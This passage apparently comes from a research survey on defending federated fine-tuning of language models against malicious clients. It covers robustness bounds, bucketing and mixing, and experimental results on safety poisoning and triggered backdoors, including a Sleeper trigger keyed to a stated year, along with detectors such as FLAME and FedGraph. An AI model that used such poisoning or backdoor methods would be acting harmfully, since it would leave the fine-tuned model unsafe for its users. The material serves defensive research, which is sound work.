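The bounds so far concern the error that remains after unlimited training. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) also study how much computation it takes to get down to that error. They split the total error into a "Byzantine error", which never goes away, and an optimisation error, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients.

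Their analysis covers aggregation rules whose output stays within a certain distance of the honest mean:

$$\|\text{output} - \text{honest mean}\|^2 \le \rho\delta \times \text{variance of the honest updates}$$

A smaller ρ means a better rule. Shi and colleagues prove that the Byzantine error, measured as the length of the gradient, is at least of order $\sqrt{\rho\delta}\,\zeta$. On the same scale, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound is $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$. The bounds differ because Shi and colleagues consider the worst rule with a given ρ, while Karimireddy and colleagues consider the best rule that ignores clients' identities.

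The computation needed to reduce the optimisation error includes a term that grows with ρδ and with the sampling noise in each client's gradients. Adding clients does not shrink this term. In ordinary distributed training, the clients' noise averages out, but noise from individual clients can still distort the result of a robust rule. In the general case, where the loss may have many valleys, the term grows with the inverse fourth power of the target error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many gradients. Shi and colleagues construct training methods that match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

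The constants in the error guarantees differ a lot between aggregation rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives upper bounds on the squared error as multiples of the honest variance. With 10% of clients malicious, these bounds are 6.75 for Krum, 5.06 for the median and 0.84 for the trimmed mean, while no rule can guarantee less than 0.125. The paper also proves that the worst-case multiple for Krum and the median never falls below one third, even with a single malicious client among thousands. The proof uses clients split between +1 and −1, much like Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier example.

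### Mixing updates before aggregation

These rules do badly when honest updates are far apart, so Karimireddy and colleagues propose bringing the updates closer together first, through bucketing. In each round the server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group, and gives the averages to an existing rule such as Krum. If half the honest clients hold +1 and half hold −1, a bucket with one of each contributes 0, which is the correct mean even though no single client sent it.

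Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but one malicious client is enough to contaminate a whole bucket. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and each bucket holds $s = 2$ clients. If the malicious clients all land in different buckets, they contaminate four of the ten, which doubles the malicious share from 20% of clients to 40% of buckets. Over random shuffles, an average of 3.7 buckets are contaminated. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that buckets of two can therefore lower a rule's breakdown point from 50% to 25%.

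When Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any attackers, buckets of two recovered much of the accuracy that Krum and the median had lost. Krum rose from 89.90% to 93.27% and the median from 80.36% to 95.59%, compared with 98.74% for plain averaging. In another test, five of the 25 clients were malicious and sent updates that the server could not tell from honest ones. Bucketing raised Krum from 37.33% to 53.15% and the median from 64.27% to 78.60%, but plain averaging scored about 93%, so both defences still did more harm than good. Plain averaging is not a safe choice in general, however, because it has no protection against extreme updates.

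Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues propose in *Fixing by Mixing*, chooses the groups by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each client's update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the client's own, and then applies an existing rule. In the earlier example of seven clients with differing honest updates, where the honest mean is 1, each value becomes the average of five:

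| Original value | Client | The five values averaged | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | honest | −4, −1, 1, 1.9, 2.1 | 0 |
| −1 | honest | −4, −1, 1, 1.9, 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | honest | −1, 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | malicious | −1, 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3 | 1.4 |
| 2.1 | malicious | −1, 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | honest | 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3, 6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | honest | 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3, 6 | 2.8 |

Mixing reduces the variance of the honest clients' values from 11.6 to 1.6. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean now all return 1.4, which is closer to the honest mean than before, when Krum and the median returned about 1.9 and the trimmed mean returned 1.67. This limits the damage in this example, but it doesn't give clients with unusual data equal weight. The honest clients at −4 and 6 each enter only two of the seven averages, while both malicious clients enter all seven.

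Allouah and colleagues prove that, after mixing, the honest variance plus the squared shift in the honest mean is at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. This bound guarantees a reduction only if fewer than one in nine clients are malicious. Wang and colleagues give the corresponding condition for a rule's overall guarantee. Under that condition, mixing provably helps Krum when up to about 10% of clients are malicious.

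In experiments, mixing also worked above that share. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and split the data with a Dirichlet α of 0.1. They ran five different attacks against each defence, and the worst result for each was:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
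| Median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Without attackers, the classifier reached 98.03% accuracy, 19 points above the best combination. These figures are the highest accuracy each run reached at any point in training.

Mixing requires the server to choose $f$ in advance and to compare every pair of clients. The comparisons take about as long as Krum's, which is not long for ten or fifteen clients. A bigger drawback for detection is that neither mixing nor bucketing identifies individual clients. A suspicious bucket of two may contain one honest client and one malicious one, and a mixed update is an average over most of the federation. An operator who wants to remove an attacker permanently, or to warn an honest client that its data are corrupt, needs a separate method to identify that client.

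Clipping does not require grouping. The server starts from a guess at the average and moves any update that is too far away closer to that guess. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test with only honest clients, clipping matched plain averaging at 98.78% accuracy. However, the right clipping distance depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server does not know. Wang and colleagues prove that outliers still bias the result, and that this bias grows with both the differences among honest clients and the share of clients that are malicious.

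### How far the theory reaches

The lower bounds are worst-case results, so they show that some federations defeat every algorithm, but not that every mixed federation does. A client that trains on harmful requests may send an update very different from any honest client's, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

The bounds also assume that the server sees only the updates. In the example with nine clients at 0 and one at 10, a trusted set of medical questions could distinguish the two worlds by showing whether the unusual update improves the model's answers. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier methods overcame differences between clients when the server held the whole training set, which a server in federated learning does not have.

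A model flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once would also avoid the bound. When it fits all the data, each honest client's gradient is zero, so $G$ is zero too. As training approaches that point, honest updates become more alike and malicious ones stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum if $B^2$ is below $1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. With $c = 1$ and 10% of clients malicious, $B^2$ must be below 1/6. They consider models this flexible typical of realistic settings, but federated fine-tuning may be an exception. LoRA trains less than 1% of the parameters, and training is short. Honest clients' chat logs may also conflict, with one client's containing a compliant answer to a request and another's containing a refusal, so that no single model fits both perfectly.

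Other assumptions match language models only loosely. The theorems mostly treat an update as a single gradient, whereas a LoRA client returns the result of several training steps on two matrices. The theorems also assume that malicious clients are a minority each time the server aggregates, but sampling three clients at random from ten can easily violate this. The constants are also hard to measure. Allouah and colleagues had to approximate $G$ and $B$ with a heuristic even for a simple digit classifier. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on gradient dissimilarity as standard in the field, and the error bound for its method still contains ζ. Its experiments also use handwritten digits.

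For chatbots, the most important limitation of these bounds is that they all measure error as the average loss on honest clients' data, which can hide a serious attack. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, the backdoor changes at most 0.01% of the answers, however harmful those answers are. Karimireddy and colleagues state that they study the model's overall accuracy and leave targeted backdoors as an open problem. A method can therefore achieve the best possible error under these theorems and still fail to stop safety poisoning. Conversely, a large error may only mean that the model has become worse at a subject such as medicine, while it still refuses harmful requests as before.

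## Experiments: outlier tests against poisoned federated fine-tuning

Most experiments with outlier tests on language models measure how safe the final model is, not the TPR and FPR. A low safety score shows that a defence failed, but not whether it missed malicious clients, excluded honest ones, or both.

### Safety poisoning among chat clients

Ye and colleagues ran the first trials against safety poisoning in 2024, in the federation described earlier, with three malicious clients among ten and three clients sampled per round. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. This version has no safety training, so it had to learn from the honest clients' data to refuse harmful requests. In each run, all the honest clients used chats from the same collection, either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients trained on compliant answers to harmful requests,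 taken either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset with human labels, or from MaliciousGen, which Ye and colleagues generated with a language model.

These are the MD-Judge scores on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Higher is safer.

| Method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 43.27 | 66.15 | 43.27 |
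| FedAvg | 25.96 | 12.31 | 11.35 | 5.78 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 9.42 | 16.73 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 7.12 | 12.12 | 9.04 |
| Median | 23.85 | 10.58 | 13.65 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 14.04 | 9.62 | 5.96 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 10.96 | 12.12 | 6.35 |
| Residual reweighting | 23.65 | 10.77 | 10.19 | 6.15 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the attack lowered the model's score by 40 points, and Krum, the best of the six defences, recovered two of them. In 11 of the 24 combinations of defence and data, the defended model scored lower than the model trained with plain averaging.

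Many of these differences are probably noise. When Ye and colleagues ran the same six defences on WildChat without any attacker, the scores ranged from 40.00 to 46.15, all within 3.3 points of FedAvg's 43.27. Under attack, 21 of the 24 defended models were also within 3.3 points of FedAvg.

According to the abstract, existing defences improved scores by at most 4 percentage points, but the full results include larger gains. Krum raised the MD-Judge score by 5.4 points with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. On the simpler check, which searches answers for refusal phrases, DnC raised the score for WildChat and MaliciousGen from 30.58 to 45.58. The model scored 79.04 without attackers, so DnC recovered less than a third of the loss from the attack. MD-Judge rated only 9% of the same DnC model's answers safe.

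The number of malicious clients affected the results in no clear pattern. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the phrase check gave:

| Malicious clients out of ten | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 |
| 2 | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 |
| 3 | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 |
| 4 | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 |

Krum and DnC helped a lot against two malicious clients but made results worse against one. FedAvg scored slightly higher with three malicious clients than with two, which is another sign that single runs are noisy.

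Ye and colleagues also tried larger federations, again with 30% of clients malicious. With 100 clients, the attack lowered the MD-Judge score from 54.62 to 9.42, and DnC, the better of the two defences they tested, raised it to 15.19. When each honest client held half chat and half programming data, the score fell from 42.12 to 7.50, and Krum raised it to 12.12. The attack also worked on another model, Mistral-7B.

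In another trial, Ye and colleagues compared the clients' updates directly. Two honest clients held LMSYS-Chat, two held WildChat and two held Dromedary-verbose, another set of instructions and answers. Two malicious clients held BeaverTails and two held MaliciousGen. After round 100, a map of the cosine similarity between every pair of updates showed no distinct clusters, so a server could not pick out the malicious clients as a group. Krum gave zero weight to two of the six honest clients, an FPR of 33%. FoolsGold, DnC and residual reweighting also gave some weight to malicious clients.

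### The same tests on newer models

Tao and colleagues repeated the main trials in 2026 on newer models. They kept the four datasets, the ten clients and the samples of three, but used smaller LoRA matrices (rank 8 instead of 32) and added FLAME to the defences. With LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails and three malicious clients, the MD-Judge scores were:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
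| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 59.04 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 67.12 |
| FLAME | 18.46 | 61.15 |
| FoolsGold | 18.08 | 60.96 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.35 | 43.46 |
| Residual reweighting | 12.12 | 45.00 |

On Llama3.1-8B, the outlier tests did about as badly as on Llama2-7B. Multi-Krum recovered 6 of the 61 points lost. When the honest clients held WildChat, none of the tests beat FedAvg by more than 0.2 points with either malicious dataset.

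On Qwen2.5-7B, several of the same tests recovered a substantial part of the loss. DnC regained 23 of the 52 points lost in the setting above, and FLAME regained 38 of 65 with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. FoolsGold was less reliable, scoring 23.85 in the second setting, below FedAvg's 31.35.

The larger gain on Qwen2.5-7B doesn't necessarily mean that the tests caught more malicious clients there. When Tao and colleagues used no defence, reducing the number of malicious clients from three to two raised the score by 22.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B but by only 6.0 on Llama3.1-8B. The best test on each model raised the score by almost the same amounts, 22.9 and 5.8 points. A filter that removed about a third of the malicious influence could therefore explain both results. Even a small amount of poisoning removes most of Llama3.1-8B's safety, so partial filtering helps little.

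### Changing only the honest clients' data

Li and colleagues tested heterogeneity more directly, by changing the honest clients' data while keeping the model, attack and number of clients the same. They mixed whole subjects instead of varying a Dirichlet α. The 12 honest clients all held medical exam questions, all held maths problems, or were split evenly, with six on each subject. Three malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. All 15 clients took part in every round, so sampling could not produce a round with a malicious majority.

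The model was Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a small model from Microsoft that already refuses most harmful requests. Li and colleagues tried four defences, including two that are new here. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering shortens long updates and then clusters the clients. After 20 rounds, the ASR on AdvBench, where lower is safer, was:

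| Method | Medicine only | Maths only | Medicine and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 1.3%. A second list of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, gave much the same pattern.

The ClippedClustering results are the strongest evidence in these experiments that heterogeneity can make a test fail. ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely when all honest clients worked on medicine or all worked on maths, but it failed when the federation contained both. The jump of nearly 80 points is far larger than the differences between runs that Ye and colleagues saw without an attacker.

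DnC may have failed as its design suggests, by treating the difference between medicine and maths as the attack. In the mixed federation, the model trained with DnC answered 52.0% of medical questions correctly, compared with 59.5% under plain averaging, while its maths accuracy was slightly higher (83.2% versus 82.8%). DnC would produce this pattern if it removed mostly medical clients. ClippedClustering did not reduce medical accuracy (61.1%, with 81.3% on maths), so it probably failed in some other way.

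DnC also failed when every honest client had a random sample of the same maths dataset, so differences in subject cannot explain this result. The ASR was 85.5%, much worse than with no defence. DnC may have removed honest clients instead of malicious ones, since excluding three honest clients would raise the malicious share from 20% to 25%.

Another trial by Li and colleagues shows why early detection matters. Nine honest clients trained on medical questions, and three malicious clients took part only at the start. Within five rounds, the ASR reached as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. It then changed little over several rounds with only honest clients. A detector that needs ten rounds of evidence could therefore identify every attacker and still leave the server with an unsafe model.

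### When filtering increases the malicious share

Chen and colleagues measured which clients FLAME and FreqFed excluded. They planted backdoors in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat that made the model give negative or insulting answers when a trigger appeared. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. The malicious clients poisoned half of their own data and made their updates 1.2 times as long. The honest clients' data differed only mildly, because the texts were sorted into five groups by length and split among the clients with a Dirichlet α of 0.9.

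Both defences did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over five kinds of backdoor, FLAME excluded 15.94% of malicious clients (its TPR) and 49.50% of honest ones (its FPR). FreqFed excluded 23.25% of malicious clients and 51.66% of honest ones. Each defence was more than twice as likely to exclude an honest client as a malicious one. FLAME's TPRs for the five backdoors actually average 19.0%, but this is still less than half its FPR.

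If four of the ten clients are malicious, these rates imply the following average numbers of accepted clients:

| Filter | Malicious clients accepted | Honest clients accepted | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| FLAME, TPR 15.94% | 3.36 | 3.03 | 53% |
| FLAME, TPR 19.0% | 3.24 | 3.03 | 52% |
| FreqFed | 3.07 | 2.90 | 51% |

Filtering raised the malicious share of the remaining clients from 40% to slightly over half. Excluding the same number of clients at random would have left the expected share at 40%. Filtering also raised the average attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present, from 68% under FedAvg to 74% under FLAME and 72% under FreqFed.

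FLAME's minimum cluster size, six clients out of ten, may explain this. Malicious updates tend to be alike, as Chen and colleagues observed, so a cluster that forms around four malicious clients needs only two honest ones to reach the minimum. If it includes three honest clients, FLAME accepts all the malicious clients and excludes half of the honest ones, which gives a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 50%. The measured averages are not far from these rates.

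Simpler tests did little better. In the same setting, the geometric median left attack success rates (ASRs) between 47% and 91%. Compressing the updates to a few dimensions before clustering them left ASRs between 25% and 78%.

However, the results varied a lot between models and backdoors. On Mistral-7B, with a backdoor that made the model refuse legitimate requests, FLAME reduced one ASR from 38.64% to 5.49%, and FreqFed reduced it to 1.03%. Against a different trigger on the same model, FreqFed raised the ASR from 22.34% to 83.67%.

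These numbers may also not carry over to a well-trained model. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 for FedAvg, 101,000 for FLAME and 459,000 for FreqFed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a working language model usually scores well below 100 on ordinary prose. If training damaged the models this much, the honest updates may have been unusually erratic and so harder to cluster.

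### Where Krum and FreqFed worked

Two of these tests did well in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), which studies a federation without malicious clients. An outsider puts backdoor examples into public or crowd-sourced data, and honest clients unknowingly train on them. Excluding one of these clients counts as a false alarm, even though it protects the model.

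Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on two sets of factual questions, usually with ten clients. The trigger was either an ordinary word or an inserted string of letters. When 10% of the training data across the whole federation carried the backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and nearly 100%. With only 2%, the ASR was still above 70%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

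To explain how the backdoor gets through averaging, Zhao and colleagues treat an affected client's update as a mixture:

$$\Delta\theta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta\theta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta\theta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \text{noise}$$

The share λ reflects how much the poisoned examples contribute. Different clients' backdoor parts point in similar directions, so they add up when the server averages the updates. To measure the result, Zhao and colleagues subtract the clean clients' mean update from the affected clients' mean update and call the direction of the difference the backdoor direction. They then split the combined update $\Delta\theta$ into a part $P$ along this direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

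$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\|P\|^2}{\|\Delta\theta - P\|^2}$$

If the combined update has length 5 and its part along the backdoor direction has length 3, the remainder has length 4 and the ratio is 9/16, or 0.56. A server cannot use this ratio as a detector, because computing it requires knowing which clients are affected.

The ratio rises, peaks and then decays during training. At first the shared model gets the triggered examples wrong, so every affected client pushes it strongly towards the backdoor. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the link between trigger and response fastest. Once the model has learned that link, the triggered examples produce little error and so change the model little. Updates from affected clients then look much like those from clean clients, although the backdoor is still there.

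Zhao and colleagues found that the peak comes earlier when more clients are affected. The peak ratio is highest when about half the clients are affected, and the measured ratio falls above that share. They attribute the fall to having fewer clean clients, which makes the reference poorer, rather than to a weaker backdoor.

Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. With one client in ten affected, the ASR was below 1% even without a defence, so that case is little evidence that they work. With four in ten affected, the undefended ASR was above 60%, so the tests clearly helped. They lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on average. A third defence, FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median, did not stop the ASR from rising. All three failed once most clients were affected. The abstract calls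 existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but for Krum and FreqFed that is true only when at least about half of the clients are affected.

These trials suited outlier tests because the clients' data were evenly distributed and each client trained on its whole dataset in every round, which reduced the sampling noise in its update. FreqFed kept ASR near zero here but had a TPR of only 23% in Chen and colleagues' trials. Heterogeneity alone may not explain this gap, since the two studies also used different tasks, poisoning rates and amounts of local training.

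The rise and decay of the signal also suggest that a test's early performance matters a great deal. If the server excludes affected clients from the first round on, the shared model never learns the backdoor, so their updates keep a strong backdoor component and remain easy to spot. If the test misses them early, the model learns the backdoor and the evidence fades. Ye and colleagues drew their similarity map after the last of 100 rounds, when the model had probably already learned to comply with harmful requests. A map from an early round might have shown more structure, although Zhao and colleagues studied backdoors rather than safety poisoning.

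### Separating the causes of failure

Heterogeneity is only one reason these tests fail. The honest clients in Ye and colleagues' main trials all drew on one dataset, as did those in the maths federation where DnC failed. Clients can hold quite different conversations from the same chat collection, but they differ much less than clients in a federation that mixes medicine and maths.

Sampling few clients per round is another cause. Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so it needs at least five updates to tolerate one malicious client. In the trials by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, the server had three. With $n = 3$ and $f = 1$, Krum compares each update with its $3-1-2 = 0$ nearest neighbours, so every client gets a score of zero. An implementation must depart from the formula to run on three updates, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

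Small samples also produce the malicious majorities described earlier. With three malicious clients among ten, the 120 possible samples of three divide as follows:

| Malicious clients in the sample | Possible draws | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29.2% |
| 1 | 63 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% |

Malicious clients form a majority in 22 of the possible draws, or about 18 rounds out of 100. Five rounds were enough to do lasting damage in Li and colleagues' trial, where a quarter of the clients were malicious. Ye and colleagues' model may recover a little between bad rounds, because the honest clients' chats include refusals.

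Sampling does not explain all of the failures. In Ye and colleagues' trial with one malicious client, that client could never be a majority in a sample of three, yet Krum and DnC scored about 7 points below plain averaging. In the trials by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, every client took part in every round, and most of the tests still failed.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation based on the attack itself. In older attacks on image classifiers, a malicious client might label cats as dogs, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from the honest clients. In safety poisoning, malicious clients teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail. Honest clients with ordinary chat data teach the same behavior on harmless requests, so the two groups' updates may be similar even though one set of answers is dangerous.

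Li and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, though they did not test it separately. The medical clients trained on multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with detailed answers to harmful requests, and both DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack. The maths clients trained on step-by-step solutions, which are closer in form to such answers, and DnC failed. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so a proper test would keep the subject the same and vary only the form of the answers.

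Short local training makes client updates noisier. Clients in Ye and colleagues' trials took only ten steps per round, while Zhao and colleagues' clients went through all their data. Averaging over rounds would reduce this noise, but FoolsGold, which accumulates updates over rounds, still failed on both Llama models, so more evidence about each client is not enough if the test measures the wrong pattern.

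Tao and colleagues could separate malicious updates from honest ones with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, in the same federations where Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME had failed. The outlier tests measure distance or similarity over the whole update, so they can miss a small but consistent difference among many larger ones unrelated to safety.

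## Experiments: detectors that compare clients without labelled attacks

Detectors built without labelled attacks have to rely on some assumption about what honest clients have in common. Four methods from 2026 use a narrow common feature, such as a client's position in a network of similar clients or its changes to one small type of layer, rather than requiring honest clients' whole updates to be close together. Of the four, only FedGraph has reported tests on full-sized language models.

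### Agreement among attackers as a signal

Unlike an outlier test, FedGraph treats similarity between updates as a sign of an attack. Chen and colleagues reason that malicious clients who plant the same backdoor share a goal, so their updates should be alike, while honest clients with different data should send different updates. FoolsGold uses the same idea, but it directly lowers a client's weight when its update resembles another client's. FedGraph first builds a network of similar clients and then examines each client's position in it.

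In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links two clients if the similarity is above 0.8. It then describes each client $i$ by three numbers. Degree is the number of clients it has links to. Closeness is higher when short paths connect it to the rest of the network. Betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$\text{betweenness of } i = \sum_{\{u,v\}} \frac{q_i(u,v)}{q(u,v)}$$

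The sum covers every pair of other clients, $u$ and $v$, with a path between them. $q(u,v)$ is the number of shortest paths between $u$ and $v$, and $q_i(u,v)$ is the number of those that go through client $i$. The server clusters the clients by these three numbers with HDBSCAN, using the same minimum cluster size as FLAME, $n/2+1$. Clients outside the cluster get a weight of zero.

Chen and colleagues give an example with four malicious clients among ten. Each malicious client had links only to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links. The honest updates had little in common, but FedGraph can still group such clients together because their lack of links gives them all the same three numbers, (0, 0, 0). The six honest clients therefore formed a cluster, and the malicious clients, at about (3, 0, 0.34), fell outside it.

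In a second example, the six honest clients were all linked to one another and each had a degree of 5, while the malicious clients again had a degree of 3. The honest clients agreed with each other, contrary to the premise, but FedGraph could still separate the groups because one had six members and the other four.

The method can also exclude the wrong clients when honest clients form task groups of different sizes. Suppose that four of the six honest clients work on medicine and two on maths, and that links form only within a task. Each medical client then has three links, as does each of the four malicious clients. These eight clients have nearly the same three numbers and form the cluster, so the server excludes the two maths clients, for a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 33%. With three honest clients on each task, all six would have two links, and the server could exclude the attackers. Chen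 and colleagues did not test a federation with several tasks.

Trials on images confirm that agreement between clients is an unreliable signal. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FoolsGold on several image datasets and counted a client as flagged if its weight fell below 0.5. On handwritten digits, FoolsGold flagged at least 97% of malicious clients and under 8% of honest ones. On pictures of clothing, it flagged 29% to 35% of malicious clients and about 27% of honest ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

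### FedGraph's results against backdoors

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph in the trial where FLAME and FreqFed had excluded honest clients more often than malicious ones. FedGraph reached an average TPR of 95.5% and an FPR of 2.33% over five backdoors. If four of ten clients were malicious, excluding clients at these rates would lower the malicious share of those remaining from 40% to about 3%. All five backdoors stopped working with FedGraph, whereas their attack success rate (ASR) averaged 68% under FedAvg.

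The rates are consistent with 191 correct decisions out of 200 on malicious clients and 7 false alarms out of 300 on honest ones. Five backdoors, ten clients and ten rounds would give this total of 500 decisions. Because the same clients return in every round, the 500 decisions amount to far fewer independent tests.

FedGraph also did well in a trial that resembles safety poisoning. The attackers tried to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, but under FedAvg the model complied with 40% to 47% of requests even without the trigger. FedGraph lowered this to at most 1%. The honest clients in this trial trained on refusals of harmful requests, the opposite of what the malicious clients taught, so they differed more clearly from the attackers than honest clients with ordinary chat data would.

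Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack success rate (ASR) under FedGraph is below 10%, but their full results include exceptions. In the trial on harmful requests, the model still complied with 21% of requests that contained one backdoor's trigger. In sentiment classification, the ASR stayed between 29% and 50%, but the rates were similar without the trigger, so most of the trigger's effect was gone.

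It is unclear why the method works so well. Removing betweenness hurt detection more than removing either of the other two measures, lowering the average TPR to 84.5% and raising the FPR to 7.33%. Chen and colleagues suggest that malicious clients act as bridges between groups of honest ones, but betweenness is zero for every client in both of their worked examples. It must matter in rounds with less tidy networks, which the examples do not show.

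### A lone attacker

An attacker without accomplices has nobody to agree with. If the honest clients have no links either, a lone attacker gets the same three numbers as they do, and FedGraph cannot tell them apart. Chen and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients among ten. Averaged over the five backdoors, the results were:

| Malicious clients | TPR | FPR | ASR under FedAvg | ASR under FedGraph |
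|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11.6% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% | 7.0% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.3% | 38% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 68% | 0% |

With one malicious client, FedGraph excluded an average of 0.32 malicious and 1.04 honest clients per round, so about three in four excluded clients were honest. Chen and colleagues argue that a single attacker is harder to find but also has less effect. The averages support this, but one backdoor reached an ASR of 37% under FedAvg with a single malicious client. FedGraph lowered that to 1%, although it excluded the attacker in only four rounds out of ten.

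The drop at three malicious clients comes largely from the Sleeper backdoor, whose trigger is a statement that the current year is 2024. FedGraph caught only 17% of the malicious clients in that case, and the ASR was 34%, slightly higher than the 31% under FedAvg. This suggests that agreement is not a dependable signal, since it should have made three attackers with a common goal easy to find.

### FedGraph when honest clients differ

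Chen and colleagues also varied the Dirichlet α, with four malicious clients throughout:

| Split | TPR | FPR | ASR under FedAvg | ASR under FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 85.25% | 5.00% | 55.85% | 0.20% |
| α = 0.5 | 93.55% | 2.83% | 61.82% | 1.29% |
| α = 10 | 98.25% | 1.00% | 67.72% | 0.00% |
| α = 100 | 98.25% | 0.67% | 72.92% | 0.40% |
| Even mix | 91.75% | 3.00% | 66.15% | 2.42% |

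FedGraph's detection was worst in the most uneven split (α = 0.1), where it also varied widely between backdoors. It caught at least 91% of the malicious clients for three of the backdoors, but for Sleeper the TPR was 56.25% and the FPR 15%. At those rates, the malicious share of the accepted clients would still fall from 40% to about 26%. That was enough to reduce Sleeper's ASR from 41% without a defence to zero.

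The size of the effect is uncertain because part of the decline could be variation between runs. A split with α = 100 is almost an even mix, yet its TPR differs from that of the even mix by 6.5 points, as much as the TPR at α = 0.1 does.

In Chen and colleagues' results table, the undefended attack was weakest where the clients differed most, with an ASR of 55.85% at α = 0.1, lower than in any other split. They write that heterogeneity makes the attack more effective and quote an ASR of 61.82% at α = 0.1, but the table gives that figure for α = 0.5. One possible reason for the weaker attack is that the malicious clients' own data also came from the uneven split. Their updates would then agree less, which would weaken both the attack and the signal that FedGraph relies on.

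The larger problem is that the split varies only the length of the texts. All the clients drew on one collection of instructions, sorted into five groups by length. At α = 0.1, one client may hold mostly short texts and another mostly long ones, but no client works on a different type of task. The trial therefore supports FedGraph under mild heterogeneity, but it did not test a federation that mixes medical and maths clients.

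The models' poor quality is another reason for caution. FedGraph's model had a perplexity of 353, far better than the 256,000 under FedAvg but still poor for a language model, and its answers overlapped little with the reference answers. If training was unstable, honest updates may have differed because they were erratic rather than because the clients' data differed, which would have made FedGraph's premise look more accurate than it is. In such models, a low ASR is also weak evidence that a defence works. Chen and colleagues found that heavy random noise alone brought the ASR to zero for all five backdoors by reducing the model's output to nonsense.

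### Comparing changes in the normalisation layers

A detector can also cope with differences among honest clients by comparing only parameters where they differ less. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a language model and in some designs also shift them. These layers occur throughout the model but hold a tiny fraction of its parameters. The server subtracts the layers' old parameters from those a client returns, and the differences form the client's signature.

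The server keeps the latest signature of every client it has seen in a history bank. For each parameter, it computes the median $m$ over the bank and the median distance from that median, $d$. It then standardises each current client's signature $s_i$ and summarises the result in one deviation score:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - m}{d}, \qquad \delta_i = \mathrm{median}\,|z_i|$$

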